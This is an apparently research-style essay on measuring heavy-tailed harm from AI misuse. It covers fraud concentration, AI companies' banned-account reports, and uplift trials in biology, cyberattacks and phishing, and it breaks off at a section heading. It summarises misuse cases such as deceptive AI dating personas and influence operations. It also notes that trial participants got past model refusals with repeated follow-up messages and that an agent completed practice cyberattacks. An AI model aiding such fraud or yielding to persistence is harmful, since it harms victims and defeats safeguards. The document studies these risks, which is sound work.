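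A platform's size still matters a great deal when its users are the potential victims. A British regulator found that products from Meta, the company with the largest audience, were involved in 54% of all payment-related scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. Weak enforcement may also have contributed. An internal Meta review in 2025 of forums where fraudsters discuss their work concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google.

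### When one user is an organisation

Organisations with thousands of workers run some of these accounts. The largest example is the US case against Chen Zhi, whose Cambodian conglomerate allegedly controlled 76,000 social media accounts from two facilities. Burns Koven reports that US authorities moved to seize more than $15 billion linked to the scams. That is close to Chainalysis's estimate for all cryptocurrency scams worldwide in 2025, although the $15 billion built up over years in which the price of cryptocurrency changed.

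AI vendors face the same uncertainty about what counts as one user. A scam compound with 2,000 workers counts as one user if it buys a single licence for face-swap software, but as 2,000 users if each worker has a separate account, which makes the measured harm per user 2,000 times lower. Many of the workers are trafficking victims forced to commit fraud, so the intent that defines misuse lies mainly with the people who run the compound.

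Smaller organisations can also do enormous harm. In November 2025, British police secured convictions in the case of Zhimin Qian, who had organised an investment fraud in China with more than 128,000 victims. They recovered over 61,000 Bitcoin, worth around £5 billion at the time. The victims lost far less than that, because they had invested between 2014 and 2017, when Bitcoin was much cheaper.

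Court records tend to overrepresent large organisations because prosecutors have little reason to pursue someone who stole $300 from a victim on another continent. These records show how much harm one organisation can do, but not what proportion of fraud comes from organisations of that size.

### Shared banks and laundering networks

Fraud can also be concentrated in the services that fraudsters share. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the business behind spam email from the first message to the final sale. They identified the companies that supplied the web addresses and servers, and made more than 100 purchases to learn which banks handled the money. A handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that spammers advertised, according to the project's page at ICIR, a research group in Berkeley. Virus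 Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) lists three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis.

Many separate spammers could have used those three banks, so the figure doesn't show that a few people sent most of the spam. A small intervention at the banks might still have a large effect, because spammers could replace a blocked web address cheaply, but changing banks was expensive and rare. Virus Bulletin nevertheless doubted that closing the banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

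The closest recent equivalent is the market for laundering cryptocurrency. Burns Koven names two Chinese-language marketplaces, Huione and Xinbi, as the dominant "guarantee services" of the past few years. These services hold payments until both sides are satisfied, and criminals use them to find money launderers, stolen data and AI software. The US government cut Huione off from the American financial system, and Telegram removed some of its accounts. Huione's guarantee service effectively shut down, but its vendors moved to other platforms with little interruption.

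There are more launderers than there were banks serving the spammers. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the $82 billion laundered in cryptocurrency, according to Chainalysis figures in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Their active wallets grew from a handful to nearly 1,800 in a few years.

These figures are very uncertain. A Senate Banking Committee advisory quotes a rival tracing firm, TRM, which estimated that these networks processed over $100 billion. TRM's figure for this one group of launderers is higher than Chainalysis's figure for all of them. Chainalysis's own totals also change greatly as it identifies more wallets. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised Chainalysis's estimate of illicit cryptocurrency in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, largely because the company had identified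 more organisations, such as the vendors on Huione.

Sometimes the shared service is simply a popular one. In the Ethereum study, thieves who stole valuable NFTs (digital collectibles) sold 62% of them through the marketplace Blur and 22% through another, OpenSea. Blur was one of the largest NFT marketplaces, and a thief who wants to sell quickly needs buyers. In this case, the number of legitimate users on each marketplace would have been a good clue to where thieves sold the stolen NFTs.

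### Could AI spread fraud more widely?

Most of these records suggest that large organisations take much of the money. Cheap AI could change that by making small frauds worth the effort. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a scammer who pays for every turn of a conversation, whether with a real victim or an AI decoy designed to waste the scammer's time. The scammer's earnings fall as the share of decoys rises, and turn negative once decoys make up somewhat more than 55% of targets.

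If each conversation costs less, scammers can profit from smaller thefts. Suppose a conversation costs $10 in labour and one in 200 ends in a payment. The scammer then spends $2,000 for every success and has to find victims who can lose more than that. If a language model cuts the cost to 10 cents, the break-even point drops to $20. Stealing from people with little money becomes profitable, and one person with a laptop can hold as many conversations as a room full of staff.

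Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis similarly told FXStreet (2025) that scammers can start quickly and at little cost because they can buy personal data, AI technology and forged documents in a few clicks. Chainalysis data from 2024 fit this view. By the middle of that year, 43% of scam revenue had gone to wallets that first became active within the past year, compared with a previous high of 29.9% in 2022. But new wallets don't necessarily belong to new criminals, since an established gang might open hundreds of them to avoid being traced.

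A scam also requires someone to receive and launder the money, which a beginner may find harder than writing a convincing message. Large organisations benefit from cheaper conversations too, and they already have ways to move the money.

AI could therefore bring in many new fraudsters without reducing the harm done by the largest ones. Suppose ten gangs steal $10 million each, and AI enables another 50,000 people to steal $1,000 each. Total losses rise from $100 million to $150 million, and the gangs' share falls from 100% to 67%. If AI also doubles what each gang steals, total losses reach $250 million and the gangs' share is 80%. Fraud would be less concentrated than it was without AI, but the ten gangs would account for two-thirds of the increase in losses.

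The FBI's figures don't yet show a wave of small AI frauds, since the average AI-related complaint is for a large sum. But complaints are a poor way to detect one, because someone who loses $20 to a chatbot has little reason to file a complaint and may never learn that it was a chatbot.

If small frauds do become more common, user numbers should become a better guide to the harm they cause, and the same should be true of deepfakes that take only a sentence to request. But the ten gangs could still all choose the same little-known tool.

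## AI companies' reports on banned accounts

Records of fraud rarely show which AI tools an offender used. The companies that run those tools can often see this, and some publish what they find. Since early 2024, OpenAI has reported on accounts it banned for misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published similar reports throughout 2025. Its longest so far is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to that report, Google has also published a tracker of one kind of misuse, in which competitors copy a model's abilities by harvesting its answers.

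### How companies find and choose cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the usual process. The company learns of suspicious activity from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators review the activity, identify who is behind it if they can, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the company's filters. They also publish some of the cases. OpenAI's process is much the same. For example, it began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

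The published cases are a small and unusual selection. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The companies don't say how many accounts they examined or how much misuse they missed, and they can seldom measure the harm.

A count of bans is hard to interpret without knowing what share of offending accounts the company caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Even if those were all the accounts it banned for that reason, the number of offending accounts would be 1,664 if it caught half of them, and 83,200 if it caught one in a hundred.

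Some misuse gets past the companies' own systems. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report through outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary network. In another case, a Russian buyer of restricted goods asked for price quotes, supplier lists and tender documents, each of which looked routine. A platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude used a service that keeps no record of conversations, so investigators had much less to read.

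### Five cases from 2026

| Case | Accounts | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake local news sites run by a French advertising agency | 1 | Readers in about 20 languages | 8,913 articles, most with little engagement |
| Dating apps with AI personas | Not stated | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | Losses not stated |
| Cambodian scam network | Not stated | Possibly hundreds of people | Total losses unknown |
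| Break-ins at European political organisations | None of the operator's own | 42 organisations | Access to at least 14 |
| Phone surveillance platform in Mali | 1 | About 25 million SIM cards | Platform in use |

The dating apps had the most direct contact with people. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 messages per person. Users had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting, but Anthropic doesn't report how much they spent. The studio would have taken in $500,000 if all 25,000 people spent $20 each, but $5,000 if one in a hundred did.

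The Cambodian network had far fewer targets but may have done more damage. Its members wrote about individual victims losing thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify these losses. If 300 people lost $3,000 each, the network took $900,000, more than the dating apps would have made even if every user had spent $20. A third operation, which targeted Indonesian men, likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

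In the break-ins, a single French-speaking activist targeted political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. What happened to the people listed is unknown. Anthropic (2025) had already described a data-extortion campaign against 17 organisations.

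The Mali case had the largest potential for harm. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a system that monitors all three of Mali's mobile networks for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on local models. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. Nothing published so far links a particular detention to the system.

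### How far influence operations reach

Rare and determined misusers don't always cause harm. Most of the people behind the influence operations in these reports meant to deceive the public on a large scale, but few reached many people.

OpenAI and Anthropic rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One is for content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories are for content that spreads to more platforms and a wider public. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations it reported: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

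The Category One operator, in Kenya, used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, but the posts never spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers. The Category Four operator ran a daily Russian propaganda operation through a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found that the operations with the widest genuine reach distributed their content through state media.

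OpenAI's cases follow a similar pattern. The company's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate effort to promote a supposed think tank. The typical post got few views, though some of the campaign's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported its first Category Five operation, a Russian campaign in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Those reports took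 credit for events the operators had nothing to do with. ChatGPT may therefore have helped little in the operation that reached furthest.

OpenAI banned an Iranian group at the same time. The group had placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized online outlets under seven fake bylines, an effort OpenAI rated Category Four. The group also posted batches of comments on social media, which drew little engagement and got a Category Two rating. Both efforts involved the same number of ChatGPT users, but real editors had published the articles, and one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers.

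These ratings measure how far content spread, not whether it persuaded anyone, and the companies seem to apply the scale differently. OpenAI says Category Three operations show some signs that their content spread to authentic audiences, but Anthropic gave that rating to a Bangladeshi operation despite finding no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted its videos.

Low ratings may also result partly from the bans, because AI companies can catch an operation while its organisers are still writing the material, before social media users see it. Anthropic says it stopped the French agency before its sites could build an audience, though nobody knows whether they would have built one.

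### Accounts and operators

The number of banned accounts is a poor guide to the number of misusers. One person ran the Bangladeshi operation from 29 Claude accounts. That is most of the about 41 accounts in the eight influence operations, out of nine, for which Anthropic gives a count. Anthropic also attributes a much larger campaign to copy Claude's abilities to the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, that campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to make nearly three million requests a day.

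User counts can also be too low. One banned account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The activist who broke into political organisations used only access keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers for a month, and so would have added nothing to Claude's user count.

People who misuse AI also use it for legitimate work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for armed drones, but eight of the accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. If a company banned all nine and counted each as a case of misuse, it would overstate the number of accounts involved in weapons work by a factor of nine.

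### Samples of ordinary use

Investigators start from suspicious accounts, so their cases can't show how common misuse is. OpenAI and Anthropic have also studied large samples of ordinary conversations. These samples are much better for measuring common uses, such as help with writing, but even a very large one can miss the rarest users.

Suppose one user in a million is a serious misuser. The chance that a random sample of a million users contains none of them is

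(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If one user in a million is a serious misuser, a service with a billion users would have about 1,000 of them, and a random sample of one million users would have a 37% chance of including none. A company would need to sample about three million users to have a 95% chance of including at least one. It could learn almost nothing from one misuser about how harm varies among the other 999.

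Sampling conversations instead of users can help, because serious misusers may be unusually active. If each had 100 times as many conversations as the average user, they would account for about one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of a million conversations would then contain about 100 of theirs.

Someone would still have to recognise those 100 conversations as misuse. In the dating-app case, the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. A researcher who sampled one of those chats would probably have classified it as companionship. If researchers had also removed account details to protect privacy, they could not have told whether 100 similar chats came from one operator or 100 lonely people.

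In 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The ratio of harm prevented to harm done could be very different from this ratio of uses, because a person who checks a suspicious text message protects one bank account, while a scammer who asks for one good script can send it to thousands of people.

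Searching everyone in a high-risk group is a compromise between investigating suspects and sampling all users. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. If Anthropic had looked only at requests its filters blocked, the same group would probably have seemed more alarming.

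### The missing share of harm

Like court records of fraud, the published cases show that one operator can do great harm, sometimes without having an account. Neither source shows what fraction of all harm such operators cause.

Suppose 50 large operators each harm 1,000 people, for a total of 50,000 victims. The large operators account for 83% of all victims if another 10,000 people use the same service to harm one person each, but only 5% if a million people do. A company that publishes its most notable cases would describe the same 50 operators either way.

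To calculate a top share, researchers would need harm-weighted counts per account. A company could review a random sample of accounts as well as those its filters flag, group accounts run by the same operator, and score each operator by the number of victims and how badly they were hurt. Criminologists already weight crimes by seriousness in a similar way. The company would also have to publish how many accounts it reviewed, so that others could scale up the results.

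A company could estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two ways of finding it. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a company's own tools identify 100 operators in a year and outside tips identify 40, of whom 10 are on both lists. The tools then found a quarter of the operators named in tips. If they also found a quarter of all operators, there were about 400. The true number would probably be higher, since the most conspicuous operators are likely to appear on both lists.

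Harm is the hardest part to measure, and it mostly happens where AI companies can't see it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what an influence operation does once it goes live. Banks know what victims paid and messaging services know whom the scammers contacted, but each would need to connect its records to a particular AI account. Companies already share leads in individual cases, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI. Comparing AI services would require several AI companies to share them routinely.

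## Controlled trials and the limits of average uplift

Reports on banned accounts show what people did with an AI model, but not what they could have done without it. Researchers measure the difference the model makes with uplift trials, most of which report average uplift, the mean increase in ability across all participants. Multiplying that average by the model's number of users could greatly overestimate the extra harm it makes possible if the gains go to people who would never harm anyone, or greatly underestimate it if they go to the few who would. For heavy-tailed misuse, the more useful quantity is tail uplift, the increase in the number of rare users who can cause serious harm or in the severity of the harm they can cause.

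### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to one of two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Random assignment should make the groups similar in talent, experience and determination, so if the AI group does better by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely reason.

The control group has internet access because a model adds little danger if it only provides information that a search engine would have found. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, also defines uplift studies by comparison with existing tools.

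Keeping AI away from the control group takes effort now that search engines answer questions with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such contamination among the threats to randomized trials. If a tenth of the control group secretly used AI and got the full benefit, the measured effect would shrink by a tenth.

Participants can't lawfully make a weapon or defraud a stranger, so they work on a harmless task that needs similar skills. The trial measures uplift on that task, which may be easier or harder than the real crime.

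### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. Seventy-seven had AI models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before random assignment, and the staff who judged the results didn't know whose work they were judging.

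Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. One more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other would have reversed the ranking, so the result is weak evidence in either direction. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

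Because completion rates were so low, Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The upper limit applies to the average effect on novices, and AI might help the most capable person in a thousand by more than that.

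People with AI tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. In a second statistical model, the estimated probability that AI helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

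### The computer-based study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer. The study used eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten of the 57 participants had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one task, either with or without AI.

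Accuracy was about 5% among novices without AI and just over 17% among those with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), not of accuracy.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
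| Working time | Up to 156 hours in total | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Main models | OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and others | OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and others |
| Main result without AI | 6.6% completed the sequence | About 5% accuracy |
| Main result with AI | 5.2% completed the sequence | Just over 17% accuracy |
| Estimated effect | Success rate × 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Odds × 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

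Differences between the models can't explain much of the gap, because the two studies used many of the same ones. The laboratory group also had GPT-5, but only for about the last two weeks.

The tasks differed much more. A model can answer a written question by itself, and on most of the question sets the best model alone beat novices with AI help. On one test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Someone who copied the model's answers would have done well. In a laboratory, a person still has to carry out the advice by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that considers both studies, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

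Poor manual skills are only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyzes the laboratory participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so repeating the trial with them might well show more uplift.

A novice may also miss bad advice or fail to ask the right question. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions, and a novice using the model would have to work out what to ask.

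The size of the effect also depends on what the control group gets. In one set of tasks in the computer-based study, all participants received a key published paper. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that chance could explain. Much of the AI group's advantage elsewhere may have come from finding the right information, so AI may help people less when they already have it.

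### Trials on cyberattacks and fraud

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial run for the British government's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted practice cyberattacks, half of them with AI. Hardly anyone in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. However, most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

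Better AI had made these results out of date before they appeared in May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the same research group gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs by itself, using models available by April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. The practice systems had no defenders, so real targets may be harder. But if an agent can do a whole task, the number of users should predict harm better, as with sexual deepfakes that users could request in one sentence.

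Most studies of fraud compare AI with people, rather than people with and without AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent different kinds of phishing emails to 101 volunteers. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails written entirely by AI, and 56% for emails written by AI with a person's help. A scammer who writes ordinary spam could therefore gain a great deal from AI, while an expert would gain almost nothing per email.

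The expert could still send far more emails. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people chat for a week with a human and an AI agent, who they thought were both human. At the end, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's, so the AI's success rate per conversation was about 2.6 times as high. If AI also lets one fraudster hold 1,000 conversations instead of 20, the number of conversations rises fiftyfold. A trial that scores each participant on a single attempt would miss most of this increase.

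The UK AI Security Institute has tried to distinguish between types of offender without recruiting real offenders. It reports more than 20,000 tests of 14 models in fraud scenarios written for three profiles: people without technical skills, skilled individuals and organised groups. The resulting paper, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), finds relatively little current risk from text models. The tests cover the models' answers to each type of offender, but they don't measure what an offender could do with those answers.

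### How an average hides the tail

Suppose that skill at some harmful task is normally distributed, and that only people more than four standard deviations above the average, about 32 in a million, can cause serious harm. Suppose also that giving everyone an AI model raises the average by 0.2 standard deviations.

| Effect of AI | Share of people above the old average | People per million above the danger threshold |
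|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 32 |
| Average rises by 0.2, spread unchanged | 58% | 72 |
| Average rises by 0.2, spread narrows to 0.9 | 59% | 12 |
| Average rises by 0.2, spread widens to 1.1 | 57% | 276 |

If the spread doesn't change, 1.16 times as many people are above the old average, but about 2.3 times as many are above the danger threshold. This happens because a normal curve falls steeply far from its centre. For a distant threshold t and a small shift d, the share above the threshold grows by a factor of roughly e^(t × d), so the same shift has a larger effect on more demanding crimes.

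If the spread also narrows by 10%, the number of dangerous people falls by about 60%, even though the average has risen. If the spread widens by 10%, the number grows almost ninefold. A trial that reported only the average would show an uplift of 0.2 in all three cases.

The cyber trial and the phishing results suggest that AI helps less skilled people more, which would narrow the gap in ability. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect. If 90% of technical participants can already complete an easy task without AI, it can raise their success rate by at most 10 percentage points, however much it improves their abilities.

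Narrowing also seems unlikely to shrink the tail as much as in the table. If people kept the same rank, a spread of 0.9 would mean that everyone who would have scored more than two standard deviations above the average without AI would do worse with it. Experts might sometimes trust bad advice, but they can also ignore the model. More plausibly, AI lifts the weakest and leaves the strongest about where they were, in which case average uplift is positive and tail uplift is close to zero.

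In the table, a small shift in ability has a large effect because the normal curve has a thin tail, but nobody knows whether the relevant skills follow a normal curve. If ability instead has a Pareto tail with exponent α and AI multiplies everyone's ability by 1.2, the share of people above any high threshold grows by the same factor, 1.2^α, which is about 1.22 when α is 1.1.

### Measuring tail uplift

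Researchers can measure the tail in at least three ways, all of them more expensive than measuring the average.

A quantile treatment effect compares people at the same rank in the two groups:

effect at rank p = score at rank p with AI − score at rank p without AI

At the 99th percentile, the effect in the example is 0.2 standard deviations if the spread stays the same, 0.43 if it widens to 1.1, and slightly below zero if it narrows to 0.9. This measure distinguishes the three cases, but it is not necessarily the effect on any individual, because the best performers with AI may be different people from those who would have been best without it.

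A more direct measure is the change in the share of people who pass a fixed danger threshold. The laboratory trial used this kind of measure as its main outcome, counting the people who completed the whole sequence. The trial also shows the problem with this measure, since only nine people passed.

Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped people more if they already had better reasoning skills or more experience with biology or AI. They found no such differences, but they could check only the cell culture task because too few people completed the later tasks. All the participants were also beginners or close to it, so the comparison provides little evidence about experts.

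The table gives the approximate sample sizes needed with these measures for the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, assuming normal distributions.

| What the trial should detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| A rise of 0.2 standard deviations in the average | 390 |
| A narrowing of the spread to 0.9 | 710 |
| An effect 0.2 standard deviations larger in the more skilled half than in the less skilled half | 1,600 |
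| A rise of 0.2 standard deviations at the 99th percentile | 5,500 |
| A 2.3-fold rise in the share above four standard deviations | 490,000 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims, which would increase these numbers by about 70%.

With 77 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only a rise of about 0.45 standard deviations in the average. It may also contain nobody from the part of the population that matters. The chance that a random group of 77 includes at least one person from the top 1% is

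1 − 0.99^77 ≈ 0.54

The chance that both groups include someone from the top 1% is about 29%. A group would need 299 people to have a 95% chance of including one. Even then, a single person's results could not show how much AI helps the top 1% in general.

### When one participant has most of the points

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without science backgrounds spent five hours on a planning exercise. Ten used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used another company's model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. The mean was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi. One Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

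Reflection AI treated this person as an outlier and concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Distrusting a result that depends on one participant is sensible in most experiments, but a company looking for rare, capable misusers should investigate a score like this before setting it aside. If one of ten participants gets such a score, the fraction of the population who would do so could plausibly be anything from 0.3% to 45%.

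The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't show that AI caused the high score or that the models gave no uplift. A useful next step would have been to give this participant a similar exercise without AI and to recruit more people with the same background.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial by Amazon's researchers. They had 527 people write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with AI and some with only public tools. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with AI. The researchers set their criteria in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient definition of danger after seeing the results. Only the radiological plans met the main criterion. Amazon then changed the model, and the new version did not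 exceed the limits in a second test.

AI met the main criterion only if it raised the group average on at least one measure by at least 10% of the measure's range, and the rise was statistically significant. Suppose AI took one participant in 50 from a score of 0 to 100 and did nothing for the others. The average would rise by 2 points, below the threshold, so the model would pass. If 2% of a million users could gain that much, 20,000 people would be newly capable.

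Gupta and colleagues also limited participants' expertise. For example, they barred anyone with a biology degree from the biological section. This suits a study of whether AI helps novices, but it excludes the people most likely to be near a danger threshold already.

### Better samples, longer tasks and graded scores

Recruiting skilled people is the cheapest way to study the tail, because a test of skill costs far less than weeks in a laboratory. The researchers in Amazon's study invited more than 7,000 people and checked over 2,000 who registered, which shows that screening on this scale is possible. If they had selected the most skilled 5% of 2,000 registrants, they would have had 100 people, enough for two groups of 50. A random sample of 100 would include about five people that skilled. The results would describe only skilled people, so anyone estimating the effect on all users would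 have to weight the results by how common such people are.

Skilled participants also need harder tasks, or most of them will succeed with or without AI. If a task is too hard, most will fail either way, as happened with the more difficult attacks in the cyber trial.

Longer trials would be more realistic, since a determined offender may have months or years. In the laboratory trial, people with AI got further than the control group but didn't finish more often. With another eight weeks, their lead might have turned into more completions, or the control group might have caught up, in which case AI would mainly save time.

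Many serious crimes are committed by groups, and a group needs only one member with a rare skill. Gupta and colleagues mention an earlier study by the research organisation RAND that assigned 15 teams to plan attacks with or without AI and found no significant difference. Testing teams requires more participants because each team counts as one result. The 153 people in the laboratory trial would have made only 51 teams of three.

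Graded outcomes provide more information about each participant than a pass or fail. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a trial of 40 people testing computer systems for weaknesses, had experts rate the severity of each discovery on a five-level scale. It also matched participants in pairs before randomly giving one of each pair access to AI, which reduces differences between the groups. But graded scores can still mislead if researchers only average them. Ten people who each get one step further are less dangerous than a group in which one person completes all ten steps and the other nine make no progress, although the average progress is the same. Publishing every participant's score, as Reflection AI did, lets readers see which happened.

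*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, rather than aim for statistical power. This makes sense for rare performers, since a close study of three exceptional participants may teach researchers more than an average over 150 ordinary ones. But researchers would still have to observe comparable people without AI to establish that AI made those participants exceptional.

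### The people no trial can recruit

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't recruit terrorists, so any choice of participants rests on assumptions about who the offenders would be. Trials with novices address the fear that AI will give dangerous skills to many people who lack them. But the first people to cross a danger threshold will probably be those already close to it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and the trials described here include few such people.

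Researchers can select participants for skill, but they can't easily reproduce an attacker's motivation. Amazon gave its participants a page describing the life history and grievance of the attacker they were supposed to be. Participants can read about a grievance without feeling it, and paid volunteers have little reason to continue after the session ends.

The trials could overstate or understate how much AI helps a committed attacker. In the cyber trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI may have given them the motivation to continue as well as basic skills, and a committed attacker would not need the motivation. But half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. Refusals would probably deter a volunteer more than someone determined to do harm.

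Committed offenders might also use the models more. In the laboratory trial, some participants hardly used them, while others used more than a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but participants who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

Even a good measure of ability would leave out intent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with only twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

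The problem is less serious for fraud, because researchers can talk to people who have committed it. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scam operations in Southeast Asia, including 30 managers, money launderers and other senior figures. Most of the rest were trafficking victims. The interviews showed that these organisations already used language models widely. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on the early stages of the scam, which consist mostly of scripted messages that a model could write. The insiders could describe how they used AI, but not how much their gangs would have stolen without it.

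## Forecasting rare harm before release

Uplift trials take months and can easily miss the rarest users. A developer deciding whether to release a model can also try to calculate the risk. One way is to test the model on a sample of queries and use the results to forecast how often it will produce harmful outputs when it receives far more queries. Another is to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying and how much damage they would do.

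A sample of outputs can miss rare harms, just as a sample of users can miss rare misusers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a harmful output with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times a day on a popular service. A reliable direct estimate of even a one-in-100,000 probability may take about a million samples.

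### Extending a line from the riskiest queries

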